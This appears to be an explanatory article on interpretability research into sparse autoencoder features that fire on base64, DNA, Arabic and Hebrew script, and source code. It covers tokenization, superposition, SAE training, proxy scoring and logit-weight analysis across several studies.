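# Sparse autoencoder features for base64, code, scripts and other encoded text

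## Encoded text, tokens and feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyze the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a combination of features from a long list, called the dictionary, with only a few active at a time. Many features respond to a topic or a particular word, but others respond to the format of the text, such as base64 (a way of writing any data in letters, digits and two symbols), source code, Arabic script or the letters of a DNA sequence. These features become active when a stretch of that format begins and stay active, more or less, until it ends.

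Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used four of these features as their main worked examples: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA and base64. Formats make good test cases because a short program can recognise them, whereas it is hard to write one that scores how much a passage concerns a topic such as fantasy games. A larger dictionary replaced the single base64 feature with several, so it is unclear how many base64 features the model has, or whether the count means anything. A feature that marks encoded text might also help to catch users who encode a request to get it past a safety filter.

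### Base64

Base64 exists because some systems for storing or sending data accept only plain text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for the format, defines an alphabet of 64 characters. The capitals A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25, the lowercase letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. Each character carries six bits, enough to express any number from 0 to 63. A byte has eight bits, so an encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six.

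The word "Cat" consists of the bytes 67, 97 and 116:

```
letters        C        a        t
bytes       01000011 01100001 01110100
regrouped   010000 110110 000101 110100
numbers       16     54     5      52
base64        Q      2      F      0
```

Base64 encodes "Cat" as Q2F0. Three spaces, each byte 32, give the six-bit numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which are written ICAg, and six spaces give ICAgICAg. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, the encoder pads it with zero bits and marks the missing bytes with equals signs, so the single letter "f" becomes Zg==.

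Because base64 groups bytes in threes, a word has no fixed encoding. "Cat" becomes Q2F0, but with a space before it the code is IENhdA==, which has no block in common with the first. A reader therefore has to know where each group of four characters starts. Josefsson warns that the encoding hides a password from the eye without protecting it, and that it has a characteristic probability distribution that a codebreaker can use. Plain English text, for example, leaves a trace because it uses only bytes below 128, whose first bit is 0. The first character of every group of four must then stand for a number below 32, which means A to Z or a to f, whereas random data would use all 64 characters in that position.

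Hexadecimal is a simpler encoding than base64. It writes each byte as two characters from a set of sixteen, so "Cat" becomes 436174. All sixteen characters are also in the base64 alphabet, so a hexadecimal string can be mistaken for base64 if you look only at which characters it contains.

### How a tokenizer cuts such strings

Language models read text as tokens, which range in length from a single byte to a whole word. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gets its vocabulary by byte pair encoding (BPE). *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. It starts with the training text as single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token everywhere, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as one token each. Base64 has few frequent sequences to merge,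 so it mostly splits into fragments such as zf, mF and Gp.

Most tokenizers split text by a fixed rule before merging, and no merge can cross a split (*TokEval*, 2026). The rule for OpenAI's GPT-2, which Schmidt and colleagues reproduce, separates letters from digits. It splits Q2F0 into Q, 2, F and 0, but keeps ICAgICAg in one piece because it has only letters. ICAgICAg can therefore become a single token if it is frequent enough, as it did in the tokenizer that Bricken and colleagues used.

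The way digits are tokenized matters for base64 features. Two neighbouring digits sit in the same piece, and pairs like 89 are common enough in ordinary text for BPE to give them a token. Bricken and colleagues point out that their model therefore never receives the sequence Bq, 8, 9, mp, because the tokenizer always produces Bq, 89, mp. A token with a lone digit thus implies that the next character is not a digit. In a random base64 string, 10 of the 64 possible characters are digits, so this rules out about 16% of the probability for the next character, which a model can use to improve its predictions.

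Whether a single-digit token marks the end of a run of digits depends on the tokenizer. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared how a dozen models split numbers. GPT-3 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 used plain BPE, which splits numbers inconsistently. In GPT-3's vocabulary, for example, 710 may have its own token while 711 has none. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split runs of digits into threes from the left, so only the last chunk can be shorter than three digits, and a single-digit token still marks the end of a run. Llama 2 and Mistral gave every digit its own token, so a single-digit token no longer shows whether more digits follow. A recent tokenizer described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) groups digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, and a single-digit token can come before more digits. A feature for single digits in base64 therefore depends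 partly on the tokenizer and should not be expected in every model.

In scripts other than Latin, some of the tokens on which a script feature is active are only parts of letters. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and two for an Arabic letter. The letter ث, for instance, is the byte D8 followed by the byte AB. BPE starts from bytes, and if a pair is too rare in the training text to be merged, the letter stays split into two tokens, which Bricken and colleagues write as \xd8 and \xab. The first token roughly indicates the script, since most of the basic Arabic letters begin with D8 or D9, and the second identifies the letter. Tamil letters take three bytes, and the same tokenizer typically splits them into a two-byte token and a one-byte token.

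DNA sequences use plain capitals and do not have this problem, but their tokens are ambiguous. CAT can be three nucleotides or an animal, just as fr can be a base64 fragment or an abbreviation for French. A model has to use the preceding text to tell which kind of string it is in.

### Neurons and superposition

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result at each token separately. The MLP contains neurons, and each neuron produces a number for each token, called its activation. A layer with 512 neurons therefore describes each token with a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional activation space.

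Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, define it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a feature is a direction in activation space and need not line up with any neuron. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up any overlapping features active on the same token, which is called interference. If every feature is rare, overlapping features are seldom active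 together, so there is little interference.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature pushes a number up from zero and the second pushes it down. If both are rare, the sign almost always shows which one is present. Applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the first feature nearly perfectly, and flipping the sign beforehand recovers the second. A purely linear readout cannot do this, and Shi and colleagues put the loss at half or more of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Formats seem well suited to sharing a dimension in this way, because a token hardly ever belongs to a DNA sequence and a Hebrew sentence at once. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about languages in general.

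Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron is on only in the first situation, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on in the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Their attempts to train models with monosemantic neurons failed for this kind of reason, and they turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

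### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE receives the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ for one token and tries to rebuild it from a few features. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

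The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_d$, takes a weighted sum of the neurons for each feature, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The numbers in $\mathbf{f}$ are the feature activations, and a feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus $\mathbf{b}_d$.

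Training minimises the third line, averaged over many tokens. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature adds to it. Suppose the other features leave a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ unexplained, and one more feature, with direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, could help explain it. The best activation for that feature is $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore sets weak activations to zero and makes the rest slightly too small. The encoder only approximates this best choice because it computes all activations in one step.

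The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in a parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. Bricken and colleagues kept them separate and found that when several features have similar directions, as the base64 features do, their encoder weights differ more than the directions do, which helps distinguish the features.

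The loss has no term for base64 or any other human category, or for the model's predictions. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ and the dictionary size, which is the length of $\mathbf{f}$. With a larger dictionary, the SAE can rebuild the activations more accurately and include features for rarer or narrower things, which a smaller dictionary has to represent with broader features.

Newer SAEs often change how the encoder enforces sparsity. *Position* (2025), a paper on uses of SAEs, describes the TopK variant, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists many other variants. The L1 version is still a common way to present SAEs, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces them with essentially the same three equations.

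### Context features, token features and dense features

A *context feature* is active on most tokens in one kind of text, whatever the token. For example, the DNA feature fires on both AGT and GCC. A *single-token feature* fires on one token, such as a P at the start of a word, wherever it occurs. A *token-in-context feature* fires on particular tokens only in a particular context. Bricken and colleagues found one for "the" in mathematical writing and one for the opening angle bracket in HTML. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting. Cunningham and colleagues found separate features for apostrophes in words like "we'll" and in words like "don't". A feature for digits inside base64 is also a token-in-context feature.

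A context feature may be active on hundreds of tokens in a row and still be inactive on most text. Its density, the share of all tokens on which it fires, distinguishes it from a feature that is active all the time. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, so a feature that fired on all of those tokens and no others would have a density of 0.0013. This is slightly above their typical range of one in a million to one in a thousand. By a common definition, a *dense feature* fires on more than 10% of all tokens, a threshold about 77 times the density of the Arabic feature. Researchers have had to investigate separately whether dense features reflect the model or the training of the SAE.

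### The model that Bricken and colleagues took apart

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a lot of code and scientific writing. The researchers ran the model on 40 million passages, recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, and trained SAEs on about 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron).

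Each feature's name has three parts. In A/1/2357, the main base64 feature, A is the transformer, 1 is the SAE training run and 2357 is the feature's number in that run. Runs A/0 to A/5 use the same $\lambda$ but increasingly large dictionaries, with 512 features in A/0, 4,096 in A/1 and 16,384 in A/2. The researchers trained B, a second transformer with the same design and data but a different random start, to see whether the same features would form again. Names like A/neurons/470 refer to the model's own neurons.

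Most of the detailed work concerns A/1. Of its 4,096 features, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636 for analysis. When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from A/1, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With A/5, which has 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Even the largest dictionary therefore misses some of what the MLP contributes, and a feature absent from A/1 may still exist in the model.

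"Towards Monosemanticity" studies a one-layer model because such a model takes little compute to train for very long, and because a feature's effect on the next-token prediction is then close to linear and can nearly be read off the weights. The paper acknowledges that this choice makes the results less likely to carry over to deeper models. Its four format features were chosen because they are easy to check, so they are weak evidence of how clean a typical feature is. It is still the most detailed study of format features, though, and the newer work on larger models is discussed below mainly as a test of its findings.

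## Finding a feature for an encoding and measuring when it fires

To find out whether a feature marks base64, a researcher needs a way to identify base64 tokens that doesn't depend on the feature. A short program can identify base64, DNA and non-Latin scripts from their characters alone. Source code uses the same letters as English, so researchers looking for code features start with documents whose programming language they already know and look for the features that are most active in them.

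Two numbers measure how well a feature matches its context. *Specificity* is how often the context is present when the feature is active, and *sensitivity* is how often the feature is active when the context is present. Machine-learning papers often call these precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues cared more about specificity, because a feature that fires only in one rare context can't be polysemantic in the usual way. Low sensitivity is less worrying, since other features in the dictionary may cover the rest of the context.

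### Scoring text by its alphabet

For each context, Bricken and colleagues built a proxy, a score that a program can compute from the text without running the model. For a string $s$ it is

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the string in that context, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means that the string is more likely in the context than in the training data overall. A feature adds linearly to the model's scores for the next token, which are on a logarithmic scale. They therefore expected features to track log-likelihoods, and used the logarithm of the ratio.

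Both probabilities come from very simple models. $P(s)$ is the product of the frequencies of the tokens in the string, as if the tokens were independent. The other probability depends on the type of text. For base64, it is the probability of a random string in which each of the 64 characters has probability 1/64. Any other character gets 10⁻¹⁰, so a single one practically rules the string out as base64. For DNA, the letters A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4.

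The proxy for a token is the highest score of any string that ends at that token. Scoring each token alone would be unfair because the activation on a token also depends on the text before it.

Suppose the text is :zfmFGp, which the tokenizer splits into a colon and three two-character tokens. With invented frequencies and natural logarithms, the calculation is:

```
token   frequency   probability in base64   log ratio
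Gp      0.000001    1/64² = 0.000244            5.5
mF      0.000002    1/64² = 0.000244            4.8
zf      0.000001    1/64² = 0.000244            5.5
:       0.01        0.0000000001              -18.4
```

Adding the log ratios gives 5.5 for Gp alone, 10.3 for mFGp and 15.8 for zfmFGp, but including the colon lowers the total to −2.6. The proxy for Gp is therefore the highest total, 15.8, and the string that produces it starts exactly where the base64 starts.

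The example also shows that a two-character token gets a positive score on its own whenever it is rarer than 1 in 4,096, whatever text it is in, so an "fr" that abbreviates "French" could easily be mistaken for base64. The problem is worse for DNA, because a given three-letter string has probability 1/64, so "CAT" would count as DNA unless it made up more than 1.6% of all tokens. Bricken and colleagues therefore always scored DNA on groups of at least two tokens.

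The letters of a real script are far from equally common, so for Arabic and Hebrew they used Bayes' rule instead:

$$P(s\mid\text{Arabic})=\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Dividing by $P(s)$ cancels the token frequencies and leaves $\log\big(P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})\big)$. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, puts Arabic letters in a few separate blocks. $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ is 1 if every character in the string is in one of those blocks, and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with any other character scores about −16.4.

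Under this rule, spaces and punctuation are outside the Arabic blocks, so a full stop at the end of an Arabic sentence counts as not Arabic. A token that is only part of a letter, such as the byte D8, is in no block, so the researchers sampled places where the token occurs and used the share that were in Arabic script. Arabic is so rare that even a token that belonged to Arabic only 1% of the time would get a positive score.

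### How well the four features match

Bricken and colleagues mainly studied the feature that was most active in each context. For Arabic script, this is A/1/3450. It also fires on Farsi and Urdu, so it responds to the script rather than the language. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 620 times its share of the data.

When the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens it fires on are Arabic, but above an activation of 5, 98% are. The errors are thus mostly weak activations, which change the model's predictions less. When the researchers weighted each activation by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

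The correlation between each feature's activation and its proxy measures specificity and sensitivity together. For Arabic, this correlation was computed over 40 million tokens, with the proxy treated as either positive or negative.

| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Main reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | The proxy rejects sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
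| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Other features cover a common prefix and the first part of split letters |
| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first byte of letters, and the proxy rejects spaces and punctuation |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | The proxy accepts hexadecimal strings |

A low correlation between a feature and its proxy can mean that the feature fires on other text, misses some of the encoded text, or both. To tell which, one has to look at the tokens on which the feature and proxy disagree. If both were simply on or off, and both rare, the correlation would be close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. A correlation of 0.38 would then mean a product of about 0.14. That could be a feature that fires on all base64 and on six times as much other text, or one that fires only on base64 but misses 86% of it. Real activations vary in strength,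 so this is only a rough guide.

### Reading a poor score

For base64, the gap between the feature and the proxy seems to come mostly from the proxy. The activations and random examples show that A/1/2357 is quite specific to base64, so most of the gap must come from tokens that score positive on the proxy but don't activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues believe the proxy is too broad, and give hexadecimal strings as an example. These strings use only base64 characters and look so unlike ordinary text that they get a positive score, but the dictionary has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817.

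A proxy for hexadecimal would be easy to build by giving each character a probability of 1/16. A six-character string like 436174 would score 8.3 higher under it than under the base64 proxy, so comparing the two scores should separate most of these strings. Bricken and colleagues found such proxies helpful for hexadecimal and binary but didn't use them in the published analysis, so their explanation of the 0.38 is a judgement from examples, with no corrected figure to support it. Part of the gap is also real, because A/1/2357 doesn't fire on single digits inside base64, which another feature covers.

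The DNA proxy, by contrast, is too narrow. In a sample of cases where it disagreed with the feature, the researchers found that the feature was right in all but two. For example, the proxy misses TGG AGT because it can score a single-token triplet only together with its neighbour, and the space between them isn't one of the four DNA letters. The feature also fires on the characters '- in 5'-TCT, where 5' marks one end of a strand. Those characters aren't DNA, but DNA should follow them.

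In the one sampled case where the proxy was positive but the feature was inactive, the text was a real DNA sequence, and the feature began to fire on the next token. A/1/2937 may miss the first few tokens of a sequence, which makes sense because a couple of capital letters are weak evidence of DNA. By the end of a long sequence, it is the only active feature.

The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, misses some Arabic text. In the random examples, it fails to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, fires there instead. When a letter is split into two tokens, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last one, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. Hebrew has a similar pair, in which A/1/1016 fires on the byte D7, which begins most Hebrew letters, and raises the probability of the bytes that can complete one. The dictionary therefore covers Arabic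 and Hebrew better than the sensitivity of any one feature suggests, and a tool for detecting either script should count activations of all the related features.

The Hebrew feature's specificity is also somewhat better than it looks. Many of its strong activations on "non-Hebrew" tokens are on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy excludes by design. Some of its weak activations are errors on other languages with their own scripts.

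Individual neurons do worse than even the lowest of these scores. The neuron most correlated with the base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.18, and it also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. The Arabic and Hebrew features have the same closest neuron, A/neurons/489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one Arabic example. The direction of the Arabic feature draws on at least 27 neurons, so anyone studying neurons one by one would almost certainly miss it.

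### Sampling the whole range of activations

Judging a feature only by the examples on which it is most active can be badly misleading. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied neurons in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and a huge variety of other unrelated phrases, but its 20 strongest activations make it look like a detector for a fragment of German. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of those 20 were on the letters "he" in words that begin with "Schönhe".

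Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range between zero and each feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from all of them. One team member, who didn't know whether the examples came from features or neurons, rated 412 intervals on a scale up to 14 for how well they fitted a clear explanation. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Intervals with higher activation fitted better. The Arabic feature shows the same pattern, since three quarters of its weakest activations are on something other than Arabic, which a sample from above 5 would have missed. The SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one, so that other things also activate the feature weakly, or some polysemanticity may remain at low activations.

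The choice of test data can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) above 0.95. But across all its activations, less than half were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Titles are rare, and headings hardly show up in a random sample of other tokens, so these false positives barely lowered the score.

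The same arithmetic applies to encodings. If a feature fired on every Arabic token and on 0.13% of all other tokens, half of its activations would be on non-Arabic tokens. Its specificity would still be above 99% on a test set with equal amounts of Arabic and English. Specificity for a rare context therefore has to be measured on text in its natural proportions, as the 81% for Arabic was.

### Starting from labelled documents

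Go and Java use the same alphabet, so it can't be used to tell them apart. To find neurons for programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues took source files from the GitHub part of the Pile, ran a program that recognises programming languages, and kept the files it classified with more than 90% confidence. This gave 5,397 sequences of 512 tokens in nine languages: Python, XML, Java, C++, HTML, C, Go, PHP and JavaScript.

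They then averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from those averages. They limited how many neurons a probe could use. With a limit of one, the probe uses the single neuron that best identifies the language. As a quicker first filter, they subtracted each neuron's mean activation on other text from its mean activation on text in the language.

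Labelling whole files is less precise than identifying text by its alphabet. Many files open with a licence notice in plain English, so the researchers skipped the first 50 tokens. This helped little with HTML and XML, which often contain ordinary text throughout, and the probes were least accurate on those two.

The result also depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, which may find a neuron for people in general if the negative examples are random tokens. Similarly, comparing Go with English prose could turn up a neuron for any kind of code. Comparing Go with eight other coding and markup languages is a harder and more useful test.

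Averaging can also hide what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would have a high average on French text, and the probe couldn't separate it from a neuron that fires on French in general. So after finding a candidate, the researchers recorded its activation on every token and compared the same token across contexts. For example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fires on the keyword "return" only in Go. Many other programming languages use the same keyword, so the neuron must depend on the surrounding code.

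Some apparent errors came from the labels. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. With file-level labels this counts as low sensitivity, though one could argue that a comment in a Go file isn't Go. The French neuron fires on French names in texts in other languages. In these cases, as in the DNA feature's disagreements with its proxy, the researcher's category differs slightly from the model's.

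Gurnee and colleagues also set individual neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect is 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. These results fit the idea that a larger model spreads the processing of a language over more neurons, although two models are too few to establish a general rule. They also show that a neuron can be an excellent indicator of a language and still contribute little to how the model handles it.

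These findings are in some tension with those from the one-layer model, where no neuron was dedicated to Arabic, Hebrew, DNA or base64. Bricken and colleagues expect languages to share neurons because they rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues expected contexts in general to get their own neurons, because context matters enough for a model to use a whole neuron on it. Size may explain much of the difference, since the one-layer model has 512 neurons and even the smallest of the seven Pythia models has 12,288. The two papers also looked at different contexts, and French and Go are probably far more common in the training data than Hebrew. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't prove that any of their neurons has only one meaning, because a second, very rare meaning wouldn't appear in a random sample.

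### Code features in newer models

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons specific to individual programming languages in Llama 3.1. It reports such neurons for most languages but none for Java or C#, which overlap too closely with the others.

The SAE features that researchers have described for code often respond to a construct that several languages share. *Position* lists a feature that fires at the start of a code block, after the opening brace, in both Go and Rust. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025) subtracted feature activations on correct lines of code from those on faulty lines, and found that some features stood out for faulty lines across different tasks in both Python and Java.

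The same kind of subtraction works on prompts. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared the features active in Google's Gemma 2 9B with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Three features distinguished the two conditions, and the strongest is described as "JavaScript and JSON-related code structures and functions". JSON takes its syntax from JavaScript, so this feature probably has high sensitivity for JSON but poor specificity. The feature descriptions are short and based on examples, and none comes with a measurement like the 81% for Arabic.

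### Languages and scripts in newer models

The evidence is much better for human languages, because translations make it possible to control for content. The French and German debates that Gurnee and colleagues used differed in content as well as language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, including Arabic, Thai, Korean and Chinese. They ran these sentences through Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B, with publicly available SAEs for every layer they studied.

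A feature's score for a language is its mean activation in that language minus the average of its mean activations in the other nine. The filter for neurons uses nearly the same calculation. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, and one or two were enough to capture the language. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) similarly compares the target language with an average over parallel sentences in the other languages, which should approximate the sentences' shared meaning.

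A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to one language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-best French feature was also one of the two best Spanish features. A feature that fires strongly on two related languages and not at all on eight others still has a large difference in means.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether these features respond to individual words or to the surrounding text. They had GPT-4o write simple sentences that end in a noun, and replaced the noun with its translation into another language. After the start of a Spanish sentence, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more strongly than the same nouns did alone, though less than Spanish nouns did. The Spanish context also weakened the French and Korean features' responses to nouns in their own languages. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than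 for Korean ones. The features therefore respond partly to the context, as context features should, and partly to the word itself. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test used only five sentences per language.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted how often each feature fires, ignoring how strongly, on 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages. They used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's firing is spread across the languages. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires in only one language and ln 15, about 2.7, for one that fires equally often in all 15.

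A feature counted as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples of one language, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 of the roughly two million features in Llama 3.2 1B qualified, an average of 36 per language. Most were in the middle and late layers.

These thresholds are fairly loose. A feature that fired on 40% of Thai tokens and 19% of Hindi tokens would still meet the rule for Thai. A feature can also cover only part of a language. One of the English features fires mostly on conversational and narrative fragments, and another on structural elements of formal writing, such as dates and conjunctions. As a group, though, the features identified the language of new texts about as well as fastText, a widely used text classifier. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features fired on a text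 and chose the language with the highest count.

None of this shows whether a feature responds to a language or to its script, because Thai and Korean each have their own script. Serbian makes it possible to test this, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost exactly. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features active on the last token of the same sentence in each script, using 30 sets of sentences and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either.

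The overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. If both versions activate the same number of features, 0.58 means that about 73% of the features active on one are also active on the other. The overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script was 0.54, so changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than changing the words. The overlap between scripts was 0.65 in the largest model and 0.50 in the smallest.

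Script features are compatible with this result, but they would have to be among the minority of features that differ between scripts. Karne compared whole sets of features and didn't identify which ones differ. Looking only at the last token is also limiting, because by then the model has read the whole sentence and may represent its meaning more than its letters. A feature like A/1/3450 might be clearer in the middle of a word.

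### Measuring sensitivity without a proxy

Some features have neither a distinctive alphabet nor a set of labelled documents. Tian, Tian and Hu used a language model to write test data for these features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples of text on which a feature fires, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. The method needs no description of the feature, so a bad description can't distort the result.

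In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret were tested on newly generated texts. Most fired on more than half of the texts, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated texts don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A feature can therefore fire only on base64 and still fail to fire on much of it for no obvious reason.

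Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages may not hold for encodings, because Tian and colleagues cut each example down to ten tokens on either side of the active one and dropped features that often stopped firing on the shortened text. A feature that needs a long run of base64 or DNA before it fires would be especially likely to be dropped. Counting features too rare to test, they removed 51% of the features in one of the smaller dictionaries and 79% in one of the largest.

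## Testing what the feature does to the model's predictions

A feature can fire on base64 and nothing else without affecting what the model predicts. An SAE receives only the model's activations, which contain information about the input that the rest of the model may not use. Base64 tokens produce different activations from English tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations better if it has a feature for base64. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their features could in theory reflect only patterns in the data.

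The model's MLP has 512 neurons, but a weight matrix reduces its output to 128 numbers, and the rest of the model receives only those. At least 384 of the 512 dimensions of activation space therefore have no effect on the model's output. A feature whose direction lay entirely within those dimensions could match base64 perfectly, and removing it wouldn't change the model's predictions.

SAE training doesn't penalise a direction that the model doesn't use, because the loss doesn't include the model's predictions. The predictions are therefore an independent check. If a feature that fires on Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the match between input and output must come from the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by reading a feature's effect from the weights, removing the feature, and forcing it to be active.

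### Logit weights

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In a one-layer model, the path from the MLP to the logits is nearly linear, so a feature's effect on each logit is approximately

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ is the matrix that turns 512 numbers into 128. $\pi$ then subtracts the mean and $L$ rescales the result, which together approximate layer normalisation, a step that keeps activations at a standard size. $W_{\mathrm{unembed}}$ turns the 128 numbers into one number per vocabulary token, the token's *logit weight*. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between weights matter. Bricken and colleagues shifted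 each feature's weights to have a median of zero.

The feature changes each token's logit by the feature's activation times that token's logit weight. If the activation is 4 and a token's weight is 0.5, the token's logit rises by 2, which multiplies its odds against a token with zero weight by e², or about 7.4.

For the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, most tokens have weights close to zero, but a small, separate group has large positive weights. This group seems to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that help form them, especially the bytes D8 and D9. The Hebrew feature has a similar group, which includes the byte D7. The top tokens for the DNA feature are all combinations of nucleotides, such as AGT and GCC.

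The base64 feature, A/1/2357, also has a second group of tokens that are highly specific to base64, but the boundary between the groups is less clear. The main group seems to be mostly interference from other features, and the tokens on its right side tend to be neutral or slightly typical of base64. Bricken and colleagues explain that a token either belongs to Arabic script or doesn't, whereas any token made of English letters has some chance of appearing in base64. The fragment "fr", for example, may already be fairly likely because it also stands for "French", so a large boost would often make it too likely.

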